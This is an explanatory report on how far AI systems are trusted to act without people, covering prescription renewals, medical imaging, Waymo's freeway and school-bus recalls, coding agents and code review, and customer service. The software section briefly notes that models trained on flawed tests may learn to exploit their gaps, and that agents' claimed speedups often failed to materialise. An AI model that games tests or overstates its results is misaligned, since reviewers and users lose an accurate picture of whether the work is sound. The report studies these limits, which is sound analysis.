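In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) takes that objection more seriously. It accepts that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received but not their blood tests, blood pressure or doctors' notes, and that the missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. But it argues that ordinary renewals are often made with no more information. Doctors covering for colleagues approve queues of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of most drugs without contacting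 the prescriber.

The comparison is fair for a single refill but weaker for a patient who renews through the system repeatedly, because an emergency refill only covers the gap until the patient reaches a doctor. The agreement limits how many renewals patients can have before they must see a clinician, so how well the comparison holds for repeated renewals largely depends on how strict that limit is.

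The memo recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or accept a free video appointment, without requiring either. It also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list of eligible drugs. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a recent blood test. The memo had described the list as already excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so the proposed blood test suggests that the original screening was looser than intended. The state later reported that it had removed one drug.

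In July, Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills, but in August, seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first stage. That stage covers only 250 patients, so either few people had used the service or the state was not yet satisfied with the evidence.

### What these decisions have in common

| System | What it may decide alone | When a doctor takes over | How people watch it |
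|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR (LumineticsCore) | Refer to a specialist, or test again in 12 months | Disease detected, or images too poor | Repeat test each year |
| ChestLink | Report a chest X-ray as normal | Any possible abnormality | Supervised period before it reports alone |
| Vara | Report a screening mammogram as normal | Any exam not clearly normal | ATMON, with reversion to full reading |
| Doctronic | Nothing yet; later, renew an existing prescription | Complications, conflicting data, or a request from the patient or pharmacist | Review of every case, then of a sample |

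Without a doctor, these systems mainly decide, or would decide, that nothing needs to change, meaning that the eye, lungs or breast look healthy or that the patient should stay on the same drug. They pass every other case to a doctor, who would have handled it anyway. An unnecessary handover therefore does little harm, so designers can make the software very cautious. ChestLink passed 72% of the normal X-rays in the Danish test to a doctor and was still useful. A system that had to choose a treatment could not be cautious in this way, because any of its possible answers could do harm.

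Most of the decisions are also repeated, which limits the harm from an error. A woman whose cancer the software misses will usually have another mammogram in two years, although that is a long time for a fast-growing tumour. A prescription runs out after 90 days at most. Chest X-rays are the exception, since a patient with a cough may have only one.

Most cases are normal, which also helps but can make a system look better than it is. Software that cleared mammograms at random would be right about 97% of the time. A more useful measure is how many of the few cancers the software clears, which takes many cases and years of follow-up to determine.

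Each system is limited to a narrow use, such as one type of exam, one group of patients or a fixed list of drugs. These limits make testing manageable but also restrict the savings.

These four systems can't show that such features cause regulators to allow delegation, because all four were allowed. Refusals would be just as informative, and Utah may soon provide some, since it has asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals for healthcare pilots.

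## How did taxis come to run without drivers?

The medical systems that decide cases alone can pass every doubtful case to a doctor. A driverless taxi can't do this when a child steps off the kerb, because the car has about a second to brake and nobody is behind the wheel. Waymo has dealt with the problem mainly by controlling which situations its cars meet, and by building a safety record that has persuaded regulators to let it continue. In 2026 its cars handled some situations badly, mostly on freeways, and California took back part of Waymo's permission.

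### Choosing the roads

Before Waymo opens in a city, its staff drive the streets and build a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. The car's software compares this map with readings from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, so it mainly has to deal with things that move or have changed. Waymo also limits the area, roads and weather in which the cars run, so it doesn't offer some trips that a human taxi driver might accept, such as one to an unfamiliar town in a storm.

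Waymo tests its cars on closed courses and then in phases on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The cars first drive with a specialist behind the wheel. They then drive without one, carrying only employees at first, then people on a waiting list, and finally anyone with the app. In July 2026 Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa were about to reach the employee stage, according to Waymo. Houston and Dallas opened to their waiting lists in February 2026 and to everyone in August, by which time more than 100,000 people had ridden in Houston and nearly 150,000 in Dallas. Waymo adds freeways later, after separate driverless tests. When it began using a new model of car, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, it put a specialist back inside.

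California makes some of these stages compulsory. Under rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing for cars, and the company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, according to The Robot Report. An analysis for the California Assembly counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver but only six that had received permits to test without one.

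Regulators can also withdraw permission abruptly. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise lost its driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

A second California regulator, the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), oversees passenger services. The DMV approved Waymo's expansion into more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento, on 21 November 2025, and Waymo then asked the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan. The commission issued its ruling on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's approval (CPUC, 2026).

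### Stopping and asking for help

When the software can't handle a situation, the car can slow down, pull over or stop where it is. On a city street at 25 miles per hour, an unnecessary stop annoys the drivers behind but rarely hurts anyone. Like an unnecessary referral to a doctor, it is a tolerable mistake, so Waymo can make its cars cautious. A stationary car on a freeway is a hazard, so unnecessary stops there are much more dangerous. Waymo first offered freeway trips to the public in November 2025, years after it began on ordinary streets.

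A car can also send a question and its camera images to a remote worker, who might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way around a parked truck. The worker advises but doesn't steer, and the software can reject the advice. In February 2026 Waymo told the US senator Edward Markey that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. One person couldn't watch that many cars at once, but the ratio works because the cars seldom need help and a stopped car can usually wait a few seconds for an answer.

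There can be too few remote workers when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker first. The requests arrived faster than the workers could answer them, and cars blocked junctions while they waited.

Remote workers also make mistakes. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus, and its software sent a remote worker a question about whether the bus's signals were on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus, according to a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board.

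California now requires robotaxi companies to answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds. Officials can also order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

Waymo also learns about errors quickly because its cars record every mile. Engineers can replay a near miss and test new versions of the software on it. An ordinary taxi firm usually hears about a dangerous turn only if someone complains or crashes.

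### Growth from 2024 to 2026

Waymo reported 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 in March 2026, a tenfold increase in 22 months. *Accelerating our global growth*, Waymo's February 2026 announcement of $16 billion in new investment, gives 15 million rides for 2025, more than triple the 2024 total.

The most recent ride count covers only California, where Waymo provided 1.5 million rides in September 2026, or about 350,000 a week. Waymo also carries passengers in about ten other places, so its national total was probably well above the March figure. Its fleet had grown to nearly 4,500 cars by November, and Waymo plans to increase it to 20,000, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

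### The safety record

Waymo's latest safety figures cover 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo itself estimated the reductions below, comparing its cars with human drivers and counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Reduction (Waymo's estimate) |
|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 95% |
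| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 86% |
| Injury, involving a motorcyclist | 82% |

Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If that is an 82% reduction, Waymo's cars had about 185 such crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles, and human drivers would have had about 1,025, or one every 260,000 miles.

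To estimate the human rate, Waymo's researchers divide the number of police-reported crashes in the same counties by the number of miles people drove there. They then make two main adjustments. Waymo's cars spend much of their time in dense districts, where crashes are more frequent, so the researchers give those districts more weight. Many minor crashes are also never reported to the police, whereas Waymo has to report its own to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The researchers therefore raise the human injury rate, assuming that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported.

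The adjustment for unreported crashes is contestable, but the result doesn't depend on it. Without it, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

Critics also object that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars without automatic braking. The insurer Swiss Re tested part of this objection with Waymo, using liability claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. The study doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, alert driver in a new car, the driver many passengers would want to replace.

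Another problem is that Waymo measures crashes per mile driven, and taxis drive many miles empty. If two in every five miles were empty, the cars would drive 1.67 miles for each mile with a passenger. Compared with people driving their own cars, the 82% reduction would then be about 70% per mile with a passenger. Ordinary taxis also drive empty between fares, so this matters less if Waymo mostly replaces taxis.

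The figure for serious injuries is less certain because such crashes are rare. If human drivers had one every five million miles on these roads, they would have 54 over 270 million miles, and a 95% reduction would leave Waymo with about three. Three more crashes would lower the reduction to 89%. Deaths are rarer still, at about one for every 80 million miles driven in the United States, so Waymo's mileage is still too low to draw many conclusions about them.

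Whether a driverless car seems safer than a human driver can depend on which human driver it is compared with. On 23 January 2026, near a school in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *Investigation*. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that its model of an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. That may be true of a driver already going 17, but it was drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby, and a careful parent might have been driving more slowly.

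These objections could all lower Waymo's estimates, but I doubt they could remove most of the reduction in injury crashes. A more serious limitation is that the figures count only crashes. A car that drives past a school bus while children are crossing adds nothing to the injury rate unless it hits someone.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature to keep them out of the way of buses and emergency vehicles. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

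Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and every affected car had new software by 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. Waymo then filed a recall. For most cars a recall means a visit to a dealer, but Waymo owns its fleet and updates it remotely, so the recall formally reported a fault that Waymo believed it had already fixed.

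The fix didn't fully work. The Austin school district recorded 19 illegal passes, five of them after Waymo had said its updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. In one case a student was still in the road. Atlanta's schools recorded six more. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). That would suggest later updates helped, although police don't see every illegal pass.

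Testing could easily have missed this fault. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 2,000 miles and wrongly drives on in one case out of 500. In the 50,000 miles that California requires for a test phase, the cars would meet 25 buses and have about a 5% chance of making the error even once. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, according to NHTSA's *Investigation* of the first reports. At that mileage, the fault would appear about twice a week.

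### Freeways

In April 2026 six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, five of them on the same day. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo stopped freeway trips and updated the software, then began to resume the trips on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

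Eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, and three days later three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101. The next day, another car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

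On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. One covers closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had no final remedy when it filed. The other covers junctions where police direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished the update for it on 6 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but something then blocked the officer from view.

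Vehicle counts differ across reports of these filings, mostly because the reports describe different filings made as the fleet grew. The flooding recall in the table covered cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Its count comes from Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

| Filing | Subject | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
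| Recall, December 2025 | School buses | 3,067 |
| Recall, May 2026 | Flooded lanes | 3,791 |
| Recall, July 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 |
| Federal inquiry, November 2026 | Whether the school-bus fix worked | 2,895 |
| Recall, November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 |
| Recall, November 2026 | Police directing traffic | 4,488 |

One report gave 3,871 as the number of robotaxis recalled in November, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. That is the number from the July filing, so the report probably confused the two. Rivers's figure of 4,488 appears to cover the whole driverless fleet.

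These cases are examples of *shared error*, in which one fault affects every copy of a system. If a human taxi driver misreads cones, the next driver will probably read them correctly, but seven Waymo cars misread them on one day because they all ran the same software. A fleet with a low average crash rate can therefore still endanger the same road crew repeatedly in one night. Shared software also lets Waymo correct every car within days, which no taxi firm could do with its drivers, but the school-bus and freeway updates show that a quick correction may be incomplete.

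Waymo and the regulators mostly responded by limiting where and in what conditions the cars could drive. The cars stopped using freeways but continued to run on other streets. To deal with flooding, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA. A hospital that loses confidence in its software can return the scans to radiologists, but Waymo has no drivers in reserve. However, it can stop driving on one kind of road without closing the service, which makes it easier for a regulator to act early.

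### Tesla's supervised route

Tesla sells its owners software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and changes lanes on almost any road. Drivers delegate little to it, since they have to watch, take over when necessary, and remain responsible for the car. Tesla could therefore sell the software widely before it was good enough to drive alone. It had about 1.1 million paying users at the end of 2025, far more than the number of Waymo cars.

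Tesla's approach produces far more miles of driving, on more kinds of road, but the results are harder to interpret. As in the German mammogram study, they reflect the software and the person working together, so they don't show how often the driver prevented a crash. A driver who seldom needs to intervene may also stop paying attention. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports of cars running red lights and breaking other traffic laws with the software on.

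A private owner who supervises the car gains some comfort but saves no wages. Tesla has started moving towards Waymo's approach. In June 2025 it opened a small robotaxi service in Austin with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides there without one.

### China and trucks

Chinese companies have followed a route similar to Waymo's, with local permits, limited zones and remote staff. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, provided 3.4 million driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025 and more than 300,000 in its busiest week. Waymo was providing more than 400,000 a week in February 2026. Pony.ai and WeRide each had about 1,000 robotaxis at the start of 2026. Chinese fleets have also had many cars fail at once. On 31 March 2026 at least 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in traffic in Wuhan, some with passengers inside, which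 the police attributed to a system failure.

Driverless trucks are further behind. The American company Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer. By January 2026 its trucks had traveled about 250,000 miles without anyone driving. Waymo's fleet covered that distance in about half a day in early 2026.

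The financial case for driverless trucks is strong. Federal rules limit a truck driver to 11 hours of driving a day, while a driverless truck could run almost continuously, according to industry representatives quoted in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026). But long-distance trucks spend most of their time on freeways, where stopping is dangerous and where Waymo's cars have had the most trouble. A loaded truck at 65 miles per hour also needs more than 500 feet to stop, much farther than a car needs. California opened its roads to heavy driverless trucks only in April 2026, and it requires 500,000 test miles at each phase, ten times as many as for cars.

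## Why did AI agents spread first in software?

AI agents probably spread first in software mainly because quick feedback on mistakes made the models easier to train and their work easier to check. A programming agent can make a mistake, get an error message a few seconds later and fix the code before anyone else sees it, whereas a mistake by a driverless truck can kill someone before anybody can correct it. But quick checks cover only part of what makes software good, and companies that use agents heavily now struggle to review all the code.

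### How much programmers use agents

Software engineering made up almost half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. The sample exaggerates software's lead because a programming agent makes many small edits per task, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

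Estimates of how much code agents write depend heavily on which projects researchers count. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, searched GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, for traces of agents. They found them in 72–76% of projects created after August 2025 and in 26–33% of older ones. Many of the new projects were tools for AI agents, so they are not typical of software in general. In a different set of projects, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) attributed 6.7% of the changes made by people and agents in March 2026 to AI, up from 1.6% in December. Agents don't always leave traces, so these figures are probably too low.

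By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of proposed code changes at a business software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). Few other companies had probably reached that level, because this one pushed its staff to use AI and set no limit on spending.

### Write, compile, test, revise, undo

An online shop promises free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but its website charges customers who spend exactly $50. An agent would typically fix this bug in a loop:

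1. The agent writes a change. It finds the line that gives free delivery to orders "over 50" and edits it to include 50.
2. It compiles the program, which means translating the code into a form the computer can run. If the agent has misspelled a name, the compiler reports the faulty line, usually within seconds.
3. It runs the tests, small programs that give the code an input and compare the result with the right answer. One test might place a $50 order and check that delivery costs nothing.
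4. If a test fails, the agent reads the message, revises the code and goes back to step 2.
5. If the change turns out to be a mistake, a programmer can undo it. Version-control software, usually Git, records each set of changes as a *commit*, which programmers can reverse later.

Agents and programmers usually work on a *branch*, a separate copy of the code. When a change is ready, its author opens a *pull request*, a request that colleagues review the change before merging it into the main code. The team later packages the merged changes as a *release* for users.

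Quick checks matter to agents because small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete 20 steps correctly only about 36% of the time. If tests exposed every error immediately and the agent could try each step up to three times, it would complete all 20 more than 99% of the time. The real gain is smaller, because tests miss some errors and an agent that has failed once is more likely to fail again. Still, a fairly unreliable model can do useful work in a field with quick checks that it couldn't do in one without them.

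Undoing changes has limits too. Git can restore the old code after a faulty release, but it can't bring back customer orders that the release deleted or unsend incorrect bills that it emailed. Changes are easy to undo only before release, when agents do most of their work.

### How tests train the models

Tests also help companies train models. Researchers can turn the history of public software into exercises, as they did for SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark of programming ability. They collected bug reports and the changes that fixed them, and kept only those where the project's tests failed before the fix and passed after it, according to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026). A model gets the bug report and the old code, and a computer runs the tests to grade its answer.

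AI companies can use similar exercises for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful approaches more likely. If each test run took ten seconds, 1,000 computers could grade more than eight million attempts a day without anyone reading them. Researchers grading a model's choice of medical treatments might have to wait months to see how patients did.

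Software has advantages besides feedback. Programmers have published an enormous amount of code for models to learn from, their work was already digital, and the people who build agents are programmers who can try them on their own work. Software's overall lead therefore can't show how much feedback contributed. Comparing different kinds of software work is more helpful, because programmers use the same models for all of them.

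### What it costs to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, propose a model of where AI will spread, based on two costs. The cost to automate a task is:

`c_A = H / (K_C × (A + K_IP))`

Here `H` is the difficulty of the task, roughly how many things an agent has to measure to do it well. `K_C` is computing power, `A` is public knowledge, such as open-source code, and `K_IP` is private knowledge, such as a company's own records. Doubling computing power halves the cost, `c_A`. Automation saves money when `c_A` falls below `w`, the wage of a person who could do the work.

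The cost to verify the result is:

`c_H = w × t_fb / S_nm`

In this formula, `w` is the wage of the expert who checks the work, `t_fb` is the feedback delay, and `S_nm` is the expert's accumulated experience, which helps them foresee problems. A firm can afford to check a task when the cost of checking, `c_H`, is below `B`, the most it would pay to verify the result.

For an engineer who earns $100 an hour and has an experience score of 10, a delay of 3.6 seconds (0.001 hours) before a compiler error appears costs $100 × 0.001 / 10, or one cent. The score has no natural unit, and here it divides the cost of any delay by 10.

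Suppose the fault is in the design. An agent builds the online shop's database to store prices as plain numbers, with no currency. The program compiles and passes every test, but two years later the shop begins selling in Europe, and its engineers have to rewrite much of the system. Two years is about 4,000 working hours, so the cost to verify the design is 100 × 4,000 / 10, or $40,000. In the model, this figure represents the burden on an expert who has to answer for the design during the two years in which the fault could appear, not the cost of reading it.

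The two costs divide work into four zones. The examples in the table are only illustrations.

| Zone | Cost to automate | Cost to verify | Example in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Low | Affordable | Fixing a bug that a test can reproduce |
| Runaway risk | Low | Too high | Designing a database for a product's future needs |
| Human artisan | High | Affordable | Making a game's controls feel right |
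| Pure tacit | High | Too high | Choosing which products to build over the next decade |

As computing power grows, work gets cheaper to automate, but checking the results doesn't get cheaper along with it. Work that is cheap to check then becomes safe to automate. When the results are expensive to check, firms may be tempted to use AI without checking them, especially if someone else would bear the harm.

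### What the model assumes

Catalini and colleagues assumed these formulas and have no data showing, for example, that doubling the delay doubles the cost. The formula could be badly wrong in particular cases. An engineer who had worked on international shops might notice the missing currency within five minutes, at a cost of about $8. Experience helps a great deal with some faults and hardly at all with others, but the formula divides every delay by the same number.

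The cost formula also leaves out how much harm an error does. A spelling mistake that goes unnoticed for two years on a help page costs as much to verify as the database design. Harm affects only `B`, the amount the firm would pay for checking. Since a firm would pay almost nothing to prevent a spelling mistake, the mistake falls in the model's runaway risk zone, where it doesn't belong.

Catalini and colleagues treat any check that a computer can run as part of doing the work. Strictly speaking, the compiler error therefore adds nothing to `c_H`, which covers only what still needs human judgement. They also assume that experts gain their experience largely through routine work, so automating this work eventually leaves fewer people able to check the rest. This is plausible, but how quickly it would happen is unknown.

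The model is still useful for ranking tasks. Feedback delays range from milliseconds to years, so any formula whose penalty rises steadily with delay would give compiler errors a far lower penalty than database designs. But this means many other models would also predict that agents spread early in software, so their early spread is only weak evidence for this one.

### Which software tasks agents do

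If feedback delay matters, agents should be more common in software work that can be checked quickly. *Assistance to Autonomy* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reviewed 92 studies of agents at every stage of a program's life, from deciding what it should do to keeping it running, and concluded that agents spread mainly where someone can easily verify their output. Agents were most mature in testing, maintenance, deployment and coding. Companies used them to test the screens of commercial applications, to help decide whether car software was ready for release, and to watch the logs of running services for signs of trouble. Nearly all the work on requirements and design consisted of academic prototypes.

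Only 13 of the 92 studies took place in industry. Few of those 13 concerned writing code, which is the most common use of agents, so published studies are a poor guide to how much companies use agents for each task. Researchers may also prefer tasks that come with tests because experiments on them are easier to grade, so the studies could exaggerate the contrast between testing and design.

In interviews with companies, Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues also found that most of the uses people described were close to code, where a computer can check more of the result than it can for requirements or system design. One company reported that review agents had cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours. Another avoided using AI to write embedded code, the software inside physical devices, because reviewing and debugging it was too difficult.

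Quick feedback is only part of the explanation. In the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI increased pull requests per developer by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Programmers can compile and test old code too, but it often has weaker tests, uses older languages and depends on decisions that nobody wrote down. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so the study can't separate the effects of age and technology.

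### Why passing the tests isn't enough

A test shows only that the code gives the right answer in the case it covers. If the shop's tests try orders of $20, $50 and $80, an agent could write code that passes all three but wrongly charges for delivery when a customer uses a discount code. The $50 test can't reveal the missing currency either, because everyone who wrote the tests assumed dollars.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that about half of the AI-written code changes that passed tests were not good enough to merge. Four people who maintain three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 changes by people that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of those. The estimate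 of about half is adjusted for this strictness. Some of the rejected AI changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem.

The models had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, no chance to respond to comments. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and current models would probably do much better. The study is therefore better evidence of the difference between passing tests and satisfying reviewers than of what agents can do now.

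Other studies have looked at what the tests leave out. *SWE-Gate* (2026) uses 303 repair tasks from 75 projects to check whether agents also meet the demands that reviewers make. About half involve how the program should report errors, and others involve speed or compatibility with existing code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 30 changes that agents claimed would make software faster and that projects had accepted. Only 18 delivered the improvement. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't have shown that the change worked.

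Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI found that programmers often write tests to confirm one specific change, so the tests may fail a different solution that works just as well. Both faults can affect training. A model trained to pass flawed tests may learn to exploit their gaps, and Catalini and colleagues expect this to get worse as agents do more work that people can't check.

### When review became the bottleneck

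In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied asked developers to double their merged pull requests within a year. The average active developer opened about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and about 44 by April 2026. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

It is uncertain how much of this increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and estimated that a developer's own use of AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so it could have come from better models or from something unrelated. Two other statistical methods gave an effect of adoption of only 14–18%. He and colleagues think those estimates are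 too low, because the methods count much of the growth in early 2026 as a general change over time rather than an effect of adoption.

Human reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

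| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and left a comment | 39 | about 65 |
| A person approved it without a comment | about 50 | about 155 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | about 99 |

The table combines the growth in pull requests with the shares that He and colleagues report. People commented on more pull requests than before, but human review grew much more slowly than the code. Silent approvals roughly tripled, and some may have come from tired or rushed reviewers. The developers who directed the agents may also have read the code themselves, so the 99 pull requests without a human reviewer were not necessarily fully delegated to AI.

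He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is reassuring about errors that show up within weeks, but it is weak evidence about errors that take longer to appear. If agents had put faults like the missing currency into the company's code in early 2026, the study would have ended before anyone noticed. An AI reviewer may also miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code.

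Evidence on whether AI-written code takes longer to review is mixed. At this company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge after a person first reviewed them. On GitHub, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's on average, perhaps because developers give agents easier tasks, although four of the five agents studied drew more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-written pull requests received no review. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code. In the interviews by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues, two people said that for complex or unusual tasks, writing the code from scratch was faster than checking the AI's version line by line.

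### From code to products

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how far the extra code gets toward release in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted AI with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work by themselves brought it to 180%. The increase was much smaller at later stages of development.

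| Output per developer | After adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by what economists call *weak links*. Each stage needs both the output of the previous stage and human effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what to release, and one can't easily replace the other. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, where zero would mean that AI output can't replace human effort at all. In a simplified version with one stage, in which code (X) and human effort (E) matter equally, output would be:

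`Y = (0.5 × X^-3 + 0.5 × E^-3)^(-1/3)`

If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by about 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. After that doubling, faster programming agents would add little unless AI also took over some of the human work at later stages, as it has begun to do with review.

Some people gain more than these averages. Epoch AI, a research group, examined 7,524 changes to the public code of OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, the work a contributor merged would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated these times, which measure effort and not the work's value to users.

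Releases may also be a poor measure of value, since a release can contain one small fix or a year's work. So Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in some stores, but the total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Either many of the new apps were poor or people had not yet found them, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own staff, where finding users is much less of a problem.

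## Why is progress uneven in customer service, law and banking?

Customer service, law and banking are all office work on text and records, so physical danger cannot explain why companies let AI finish some tasks and keep people in charge of others. The three sectors also use largely the same models. The difference, as in software, is how easily someone can check or reverse a result, which varies a great deal between tasks in the same sector.

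### Customer service

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, launched a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's models in early 2024. In its first month, the assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%, according to the company's announcement (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). By November 2025, Klarna estimated that the assistant did the work of 853 full-time staff, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million (GPA, *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees*, 2025).

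Klarna's assistant handled two-thirds of chats, but it may have solved a smaller share. Suppose an assistant takes 1,000 chats and 670 of them end without a human agent joining. If 40 of those customers gave up and 60 wrote again the next day about the same problem, the assistant solved only 570. A company that counts closed chats would still report 67%. Klarna's fall in repeat inquiries is therefore more informative than the two-thirds figure, though the company measured both itself.

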